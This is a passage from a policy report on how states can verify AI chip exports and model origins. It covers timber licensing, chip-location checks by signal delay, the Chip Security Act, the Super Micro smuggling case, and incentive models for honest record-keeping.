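Relying on another country's test results may not work either. Standard English-language tests for social bias don't cover caste, so testers in India had to check and rewrite the questions, have people verify them, translate them into seven Indian languages and devise new measures before they could test any model. Even an accurate American certificate that a model had passed the original test would have been of limited use in India.

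Dias' interviewees came from civil society, universities and auditing firms, so the brief describes the experts governments could hire, not the governments' own staff. It also concerns whether models are trustworthy, which is harder to determine than where they come from. A poor country can do some of the most useful provenance checks, such as calculating a file's hash, on an ordinary computer, but it depends on others for the records to check the results against.

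### Making origin states build a system first

The EU faced the problem of weak origin states when it tried to keep out illegally cut timber. Under a 2005 regulation, it makes agreements with exporting countries, which then license each shipment as legal. European customs officers accept the licence, and the EU's timber rules spared the importer from investigating the wood's legality. This is almost purely delegated verification, except that the EU accepts no licences until the exporting country has built a working system.

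That system needs a definition of legal timber, based on the exporting country's own laws, and a way to trace wood from the forest to the port. It also needs someone to check that companies comply, an office to issue the licences, and an independent auditor to monitor the whole system. The EU and the exporting country assess the system together before licensing starts.

Setting up the licensing systems took much longer than signing the agreements. Indonesia signed in 2013 and issued its first licences in November 2016. Ghana signed in 2009 and didn't start issuing licences until 2025. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2015 that the EU had allocated about €300 million to 35 timber-producing countries over roughly a decade. At that point, none of them had a complete licensing system in operation.

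Importing states could similarly refuse certificates for chips or models until the certifying state passed a joint assessment. This would protect them from weak certifiers, but a state that took 16 years to qualify would miss several generations of chips. The approach suits a state such as Malaysia that wants to become a trusted supplier or transit hub better than an importer that needs to verify servers arriving next month.

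Indonesia was faster partly because private firms, approved by the national accreditation body, inspect the timber companies and issue the licences. The government still had to write the rules, set up the accreditation and keep the shipment records.

The licences also certify only what the two sides agreed to check. A later EU regulation against deforestation accepts them as proof that timber is legal, but importers must separately show that the timber doesn't come from recently cleared land. Some clearing is legal, so Indonesia could have an excellent licensing system and still not have collected the information European officials now want.

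### Hiring inspectors in the exporting country

Importing states with weak customs services have also tried pre-shipment inspection, in which a government hires a private company, such as the Swiss firm SGS, to examine goods in the exporting country. The inspectors check the quantity, quality and price and send a report to customs officers at the destination, who use it to charge the right duty.

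*Integrity for Hire* (Dean Yang, 2008) compared countries' revenues before and after they adopted such programmes. Import duties grew 6 to 8 percentage points a year faster under the programmes, while other tax revenues barely changed. Over the first five years, the additional duties were about 2.6 times the cost of the inspections. A government with weak institutions can apparently hire competence from outside, at least when its officials can measure the benefit in money.

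Yang's study of the Philippines, *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008), is less encouraging. Importers had avoided inspection by keeping shipments below a minimum value. The government then lowered the minimum for goods from some countries but not others, so Yang could compare the two groups. For goods from the affected countries, importers used small shipments less but sent more through special export zones, which were exempt from duty. This shift was large enough that Yang couldn't rule out that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. It was greatest for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, where the savings justified finding a new route.

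AI chips are valuable enough that inspecting one route could push violations onto another. If a ministry inspected only complete servers, smugglers might turn to loose accelerators. If it inspected every chip, a barred company could rent computing power instead. Inspection could still be worthwhile, because the new route may cost more or be easier to watch. But a fall in violations on the inspected route doesn't show that total violations have fallen.

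To check the ministry's 10,000 accelerators, the inspectors could visit the server builder, test a sample, record the serial numbers and seal the crates. One advantage over the laboratory tests that BIS requires for chips going to China is that the ministry would decide what the inspectors check, so they could look for signs of tampering even if BIS had no interest in them. But the seller would have to let the inspectors in, and the ministry's staff would have to check the seals and serial numbers when the crates arrived.

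Under a trade agreement, members of the World Trade Organization may no longer require pre-shipment inspection to value or classify goods for customs. They may still require it for other purposes, but the agreement discourages new requirements.

### Accredited auditors and their inspections

Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited private auditors do much of the work that BIS lacks the staff to do. BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, and the auditor would report to BIS. The auditor could also review whether an exporter had properly checked its customers. A destination state could make an annual inspection by an auditor a condition of a data centre's operating permit. Several small countries could share a list of approved firms instead of each assessing firms separately.

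Auditors would replace the state's inspectors, but they would still depend on governments. Someone with technical knowledge has to decide which audit firms are competent and exclude the rest. The destination state has to give auditors a legal right to enter, and a government has to act on what they find. Auditors also need records to compare with the servers, and they have a conflict of interest if the company being inspected pays them.

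Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the auditor its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving records and the names of the people who will show the auditor around. At the data centre, the auditor checks those people's credentials. This guards against impostors, since one defendant in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. The auditor then checks the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, makes sure the machines work, and takes photographs that record the time and place.

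Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as high but would reserve it for risky exports because it is expensive. They rate the effectiveness of video inspection as medium. In one version, fixed cameras watch the chips. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate that identifies it and is in view of another camera. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings to monitor nuclear material. In the other version, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while the auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

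A ministry with two engineers could save days of travel by inspecting a site through a live video walkthrough, and could also see a site in another country if that country's government agreed. Because AI can now generate convincing video in real time, the engineers would give the operator unexpected instructions during the walkthrough. Laser scanners that sense movement around the racks would make a fake harder, since the operator would have to deceive two different systems at once. Even a genuine video shows only what is in front of the camera.

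### Timing a chip's reply

Location checks by signal delay measure how quickly a chip answers. A chip that answers quickly must be close by, because no signal can travel faster than light.

1. The manufacturer updates the chip's software and gives each chip a secret key that its owner can't read.
2. The manufacturer, or a government, sets up trusted computers called landmark servers at known places near major data centres.
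3. A landmark server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with the secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that this chip replied and that nobody had prepared the reply in advance.
5. The server converts the time taken into a maximum distance. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.
6. An official compares the area with the chip's registered address and sends an inspector if they don't match.

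Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Take a landmark server in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 kilometres away and Shenzhen about 2,600.

| Reply time | Maximum distance | Could the chip be in Kuala Lumpur? | Could it be in Shenzhen? |
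|---:|---:|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | No | No |
| 7 ms | 700 km | Yes | No |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Yes | Yes |

A fast reply is therefore much more informative than a slow one. A 40-millisecond reply might come from Shenzhen, or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested network. The time the chip takes to sign the number also makes it look farther away than it is. The method works best with many landmark servers, since a server 50 kilometres from the ministry's data centre could confirm the location far more precisely than one in Singapore.

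The summary of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of setting up a software-only system and running it for several years at less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same study, give under $1 million for the chip software alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The lower estimate may assume a much smaller network of servers. Both estimates are far below the $179 million that BIS wants to add to its enforcement budget.

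The method works only on chips that are running and connected, so a chip that stops replying could be broken, unplugged or on its way to another country. An attacker who took over a landmark server could distort the timings and falsify the server's results. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining the method with a chip register and more servers near places with a high risk of diversion. They would use the method as a first warning, followed by a video check or a visit.

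It also requires less from the destination state than any other method. This appeals to a state with no inspectors, but makes the state dependent on whoever runs the system. If Nvidia runs the servers and holds the records that link keys to chips, the ministry sees only what Nvidia or the US government chooses to share. The ministry could run a landmark server itself, but it would need Nvidia's help to recognise the chips' signatures.

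Researchers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia announced at the end of November 2026 that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. The requirement would cover many foreign data centres without a new law, but it would not cover every buyer or Huawei's chips.

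### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make a check of this kind compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law with it.

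The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, disputes this. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives told him the tracking was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later makes Foster's account more believable, but it doesn't show that the software can resist a determined smuggler.

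The Act wouldn't necessarily require signal timing. Newsroom America lists data centre inspections and company statements as alternatives. Rehman (2026) quotes the committee's version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. It gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reveal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable." Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the text lets the department choose a single method, and objects to its call for "periodic" audits because surprise visits would be harder to prepare for.

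The choice of method matters a great deal to a state with few inspectors. Signal timing would produce evidence about chips in its territory while using almost none of its resources. Periodic audits would need people in the country, either from BIS's small overseas staff or from an accreditation system that doesn't exist yet. A company's statement would take the fewest resources but would leave both governments relying on the firm they wanted to check.

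## Why states and firms record too little

A company's statement about its chips is only as reliable as its records, and some companies and governments gain from keeping poor ones. A smuggler has a reason to lie, but a seller who has done nothing illegal may also prefer not to know where its customers send their chips. A government that earns money from the trade may not want to ask where they go either.

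### False, missing and uncollected facts

Suppose a distributor sells 1,000 accelerators to a firm that will pass them on to a barred buyer. The distributor could name a false end user on the paperwork or destroy the delivery note. It could also never ask the firm where the chips are going, and then it would have no record of the destination to falsify or destroy.

A false record is risky because other evidence can contradict it. An auditor may notice a missing record if the law requires one, or if invoice 412 is followed by invoice 414. Auditors are least likely to notice that a fact was never collected, because the files look complete without it. TSMC's records of the dies that ended up in Huawei's processor may have looked complete even though nobody had established who the customer was buying for.

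Governments also collect too little information. Malaysia required a permit to export AI chips but kept no list of who imported them, and BIS doesn't ask for serial numbers in the monthly reports it introduced in November 2026. Even without any falsification, neither government's records can show where a particular chip is.

### False end users in the Super Micro case

The allegations in the Super Micro case mostly concern false records. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer between 2024 and 2025. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared documents that named the buyer as the end user to get the manufacturer to approve the orders. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, servers worth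 at least $510 million allegedly went to China.

The prosecutors describe people inside the manufacturer deceiving their own colleagues. Its compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025, and the defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers for such inspections. An executive responsible for sales had a reason to want the orders approved. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the alleged front company accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025.

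AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, the contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer," pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate US export controls. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that the court plans to sentence him in September 2027 and that the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

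Sun's plea makes the prosecutors' account more credible, but it doesn't establish what the other two men did. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in August that an independent investigation had found its current senior executives knew nothing about the alleged scheme.

### What a seller is supposed to know

A seller's liability for later diversion depends on its "knowledge" of the buyer's plans. If "knowledge" meant only certainty, sellers would be safest asking as little as possible, because a worrying answer would force them to give up the sale or risk prosecution.

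American regulations try to prevent this by defining knowledge broadly. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. Sellers must also investigate warning signs, or "red flags."

BIS's guidance lets an exporter rely on its customer's statements when there are no red flags, so it does more to deter sellers from ignoring red flags than to encourage them to look for hidden problems. If a reseller with no website orders 2,000 accelerators, offers to pay in advance and declines installation and technical support, the seller has to find out why. If the same order came from a front company with a plausible business and tidy papers, the seller would usually have no duty to investigate further.

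The data-centre rule of November 2026 goes further by giving sellers a reason to keep records. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that BIS expects a seller to keep records of the data centre's customer checks to show that it lacked knowledge. Missing records now count against the seller. However, Morrison Foerster notes that the rule judges what the seller knows at the time of the transaction, so the seller still has less reason to keep asking after delivery.

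The standard also matters for Nvidia, which prosecutors have subpoenaed as a witness in the smuggling investigations. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers on 1 December that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then accused him of "wilful blindness" to security concerns. Both could be true, because a firm can sincerely trust customers it hasn't examined closely. Nvidia says it complied with the law, and prosecutors don't regard it as a target.

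### When honest records pay

A simple model shows why good rules may not be enough. A firm that cares only about money will record the truth when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from omission

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm makes an extra $10,000 on each chip by leaving the real buyer out of its records, and has a 2% chance of getting caught. To deter the firm, the penalty would have to exceed $10,000 ÷ 0.02, or $500,000 per chip, which is many times what the chip costs.

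| Chance of detection | Penalty needed per chip |
|---:|---:|
| 2% | More than $500,000 |
| 5% | More than $200,000 |
| 10% | More than $100,000 |
| 20% | More than $50,000 |

The maximum civil fine under American export law is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If a firm illegally sold 1,000 chips at $30,000 each and BIS treated the sale as one violation, the fine could reach $60 million, or $60,000 per chip. At a 2% chance of detection, the expected fine would be $1,200 per chip, far less than the $10,000 gain per chip. The chance of detection would have to rise to about 17% for the fine alone to offset the gain.

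The model leaves out some strong deterrents. Conspiring to violate the export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, and a ban on receiving American goods could destroy a server company. On the other hand, the model assumes that detection leads to punishment. If liability depends on knowledge, officials also have to prove knowledge:

chance of detection × chance of proving knowledge × penalty > gain from omission

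Suppose officials could prove knowledge 80% of the time against a firm that kept full notes on its customers, but only 20% of the time against one that never asked. With the other numbers unchanged, the penalty needed to deter the firm with notes is $625,000 per chip, while the firm without them would require $2.5 million, four times as much. The red-flag guidance is meant to close this gap by treating the failure to ask as evidence of knowledge.

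A check can be useful here even if it is possible to evade. Avellar and Grunewald want verification to make evasion more expensive, and a smuggler who has to build thousands of dummy servers already makes less on each chip.

### The same comparison for a government

Nobody can fine a government in the same way, but other governments can stop recognising its checks. A state that weighed only its material interests would record truthfully when:

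chance that partners notice × chance that they act × cost of lost recognition > gain from under-recording

A state might gain exports, foreign investment and tax revenue by not looking closely at the chips that pass through it. Suppose this earns it an extra $100 million, but it would lose $1 billion if its partners stopped accepting its certificates. If the partners have a 20% chance of noticing and would then certainly reject the certificates, the expected loss is $200 million, which exceeds the gain. If they would reject them only a quarter of the times they noticed, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and the state does better by not looking closely.

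Partners may well hesitate, because withdrawing recognition would leave them with less information about chips they still need.

A government also differs from the firm in the model because it is made up of agencies with different incentives. The trade ministry may get the credit for new data centres while customs officers get the blame for smuggling. Officials who want better records can fail to get them even when the country would benefit.

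#### Origin states

The United States has unusually strong reasons to find diverted chips, but it also wants to sell chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the country as committed both to promoting American technology abroad and to keeping that technology away from people who would threaten US security.

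Since January 2026 the US government has also earned revenue from some of these sales through a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. Chips bound for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls largely on chips that pass through the United States to other countries, such as the H200s that must go through an American laboratory before they can go to China. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, the government would collect $7,500 on each one and $750 million on a hundred thousand, more than the $450 million budget requested for BIS.

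The tariff gives the government a reason to count chips accurately as they come in, because it can't tax undeclared chips. The government has less reason to look for problems that would stop the sales, such as a Chinese buyer renting computing power to users it was supposed to exclude. There is no public evidence that the tariff has affected any inspection, and the money doesn't go to BIS. Still, an importing state should expect American records to be better on how many chips left the country than on later problems that could stop sales.

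The United States has even less reason to look for the tampering that worries the ministry, and if it found a security flaw, intelligence officials might prefer to keep it secret. If the United States reported no problems, the ministry probably couldn't tell whether anyone had looked.

#### Transit states

A transit state earns money from handling goods, while the harm from diversion falls on others. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the servers in the Megaspeed investigation went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Police were investigating whether the servers had then gone somewhere other than where the companies had declared. The police couldn't rely on the companies' declarations alone, so they needed records from the countries at both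 ends of the route.

Super Micro disputes Singapore's complaint that the company gave little help. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* quotes the company as saying it has engaged with all of Singapore's requests. Both accounts could be true, because a company can engage with every request and still provide very little information.

Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud over server purchases. It also has a lot to lose if the United States stops trusting it, since it hosts about 6,000 American companies, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). But Singapore's fraud law applies to lies, so a company that was never asked where its servers were going would presumably be harder to prosecute.

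Prosecutors in Taiwan reportedly searched Super Micro's Taiwan branch and two listed technology companies over alleged exports of AI servers to China, Hong Kong and Macau (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly expands AI server smuggling probe, searches Supermicro and listed firms*). Taiwan has its own security reasons to keep advanced servers out of China, and a typical transit state would not share them.

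Malaysia's behaviour fits the model fairly well. Its trade minister asked Washington for a list of importers on 1 December 2026, twelve days after the new licence requirement took effect and made poor records more damaging to Malaysia. The timing doesn't prove that the rule caused the request, because Malaysia had already introduced its permit in 2025 and the Megaspeed scandal was attracting attention.

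### Developers with something to hide

A developer might hide its base model because it has told investors that it built everything itself, or because a customer won't buy anything derived from a Chinese model. A developer that trained on smuggled chips has an even stronger reason to leave the hardware out of its documentation.

Suppose a developer would lose a $5 million government contract if it told the truth about its model's origin. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can compare them with those of other models, so the chance of exposure might be 50%. Any penalty above $10 million would then make lying unprofitable on average. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and the chance is only 5%, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. These numbers are invented, but lies about open models really are easier to detect, because fingerprinting works much better with access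 to the weights.

Fingerprints can suggest a model's base model but don't show which chips trained it. To identify the chips, an inspector would need purchase records, cloud bills or training logs, and the developer controls most of these.

A developer can also avoid learning which models generated its training data. If it buys a million training examples from a supplier and doesn't ask which model wrote them, it can truthfully say that it knows of no teacher model. The developer's home government could require it to ask, but might not want to discover that its most successful AI company depends on a rival country's models.

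### How many chips have gone missing

Smugglers hide their sales, so estimates of how many chips they move are very rough. CNAS used reported cases and other indirect evidence to estimate in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its export controls that spring. Its journalists relied on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, so they could find only sales for which someone had left or shared evidence.

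A third figure comes from the Super Micro indictment, which alleges that $510 million worth of servers went to China in the spring of 2025. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, those servers contained roughly 8,000 to 14,000 chips. This single alleged scheme would then have moved about as many chips in a few weeks as the low end of CNAS's range for all of 2024, so the low end looks too low, at least for 2025. The indictment and the Financial Times cover overlapping periods, so adding their figures together could count some servers twice.

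Without a complete chip register, the highest reasonable estimate of how many chips are unaccounted for is more than ten times the lowest. A register would let an analyst calculate that number by subtracting the chips that inspectors can account for from the number the factories made.

### Comparing both countries' trade records

When goods cross a border, the exporting and importing countries should both record them, and a gap between the two records may mean that someone lied. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei tested this in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004) by comparing Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The exporter had little reason to understate a shipment, but the importer did have a reason, because it had to pay tax on the goods.

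The gap grew by about 3% for every percentage point of Chinese tax on the product. It was also larger when similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008), a later study co-written with Peter Moustakerski, found that products with higher Chinese tariffs were more likely to travel through Hong Kong, although this route had no legal tax advantage. Under-recording thus seems to track the money it saves quite closely, and a middleman can make it easier.

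Comparing export and import records could reveal underrecording by a state as well as a firm, because a government can't edit its trading partner's records. Suppose the United States recorded 10,000 H200s going to a country whose customs service recorded only 7,000. The importing country's government would have to explain the missing 3,000, regardless of whether its officials had been careless or had chosen not to check.

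Export and import records are harder to compare for chips than for most goods. The international customs codes don't distinguish an H200 from many other processors or servers, so the exporting and importing states would both need to add the model and quantity to their declarations. Their totals can also differ because shipments are in transit at the end of the year or come back for repair. And many countries charge no duty on computers under a World Trade Organization agreement, so their customs officers have little financial reason to count servers carefully.

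The comparison also fails if both records are wrong in the same way. In the Super Micro case, the export and import records could have matched for the alleged shipments to Taiwan and Southeast Asia. If neither country recorded the last shipment to China, comparing their records would not have revealed it.

### Iraq's undeclared buildings

The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, mainly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at other sites. The inspectors could find all the declared material in place at every visit and still learn nothing about the secret programme.

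The International Atomic Energy Agency discovered the scale of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council imposed much more intrusive inspections. Random requests for registered chips would likewise miss any chips that were never registered.

In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which states can sign to give inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites. States that join must also report exports of certain nuclear equipment, and the agency can then ask the importing state to confirm that the equipment arrived. Chips would need a similar comparison of exports and imports.

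This directly addresses missing declarations by states, but it depends on each state's consent, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. If a state refuses wider access, its partners can treat the refusal as a reason to stop relying on its records.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Private auditors could help, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who finds too many problems. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a solution tested with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution.

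The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new auditing system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory had no control over the money.
3. Independent engineers repeated about 20% of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
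4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

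Repeating one measurement in five quickly catches auditors who habitually falsify readings. If an auditor falsifies ten, there is about an 89% chance that the engineers will repeat at least one. But the researchers introduced several changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

A government could copy this system for data centres fairly easily, for example by collecting an inspection fee from every operator and assigning the auditors itself. This would make auditors more honest, but not necessarily harder to fool. In August 2025, the Super Micro auditors allegedly saw thousands of convincing fakes, and a second honest auditor might have been fooled too unless somebody switched the machines on.

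The system is harder to use against a state. Gujarat's regulator agreed to the experiment, but a government that benefits from poor records has no reason to appoint better auditors. Importing states would have to pay into a shared fund, assign auditors from outside the country and choose which results to recheck. The origin state could still refuse to let the auditors in, though it might agree if it needed the importers' recognition. The ministry acting alone probably couldn't persuade the United States to accept auditors at Nvidia's suppliers.

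### Rewards for disclosure

A regulator can also give firms a reason to report their own violations. BIS reduces penalties for companies that do so, and since 2023 it has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. This encourages disclosure by firms that happen to discover a problem, but does little about firms that deliberately avoid discovering one.

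Rewards for employees who report smuggling could do more, because a large scheme needs many people. If ten people know about a scheme and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. The necessary penalty in the earlier example would then fall from $500,000 per chip to about $55,000, slightly less than the maximum civil fine for the sale. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants a share of the fines. Informants also make falsifying records riskier than not collecting information, because an employee can report a forged invoice more convincingly than a failure to ask a question.

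States sometimes disclose embarrassing facts too. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It then gave inspectors wide access, and they used the enrichment plant's old operating records to check whether its account of the nuclear material was complete. But disclosure served South Africa's interests, because it had already decided to give up the weapons and wanted better relations with other countries. A reward for disclosing diverted chips would likewise have to outweigh the trade a government might lose. Importers could promise to keep recognizing a state while it fixes a failure that it reported itself.

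### Withdrawing recognition by degrees

If partners can punish a state only by rejecting all its certificates, they may never punish it. Smaller penalties are easier to carry out. Partners could begin by doing more spot checks at the state's expense, then reject its certificates for one type of chip or one type of claim, and reject all its certificates only if the problem continued.

In the earlier example, full withdrawal would cost the state $1 billion, but its partners would act only a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of $50 million. Suppose instead that partners who detected cheating were 90% likely to reject only the state's chip certificates, which would cost it $400 million. With the same 20% chance of detection, the expected loss rises to $72 million because partners are more likely to impose the smaller penalty. That is still less than the $100 million gain from cheating.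 If better trade data raised the chance of detection to 30%, the expected loss would be $108 million, which is more than the gain.

Governments already do something similar in other fields. If the FAA finds that a country supervises its airlines poorly, those airlines can usually keep their existing American routes but can't add new ones. Thailand was under this restriction for more than nine years, from 2015 to 2025. The Financial Action Task Force puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "grey list," which warns banks without prohibiting business. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, though investors may also have been reacting to other problems in the listed countries. The UAE joined the list in 2022 and left in 2024 after reforming its controls.

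The United States is now threatening transit states with gradual penalties of its own. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November 2026 rule, and may respond by imposing import restrictions or adding parties to the Entity List. The threat is credible because the United States controls something the transit states want.

A small importer doesn't have that advantage over the United States, so it would need large buyers to join it. On its own, the ministry could still reject American assurances about tampering, test a sample of its chips at its own expense and keep using American records for their serial numbers. These steps would protect the ministry somewhat, but the US government would lose almost nothing.
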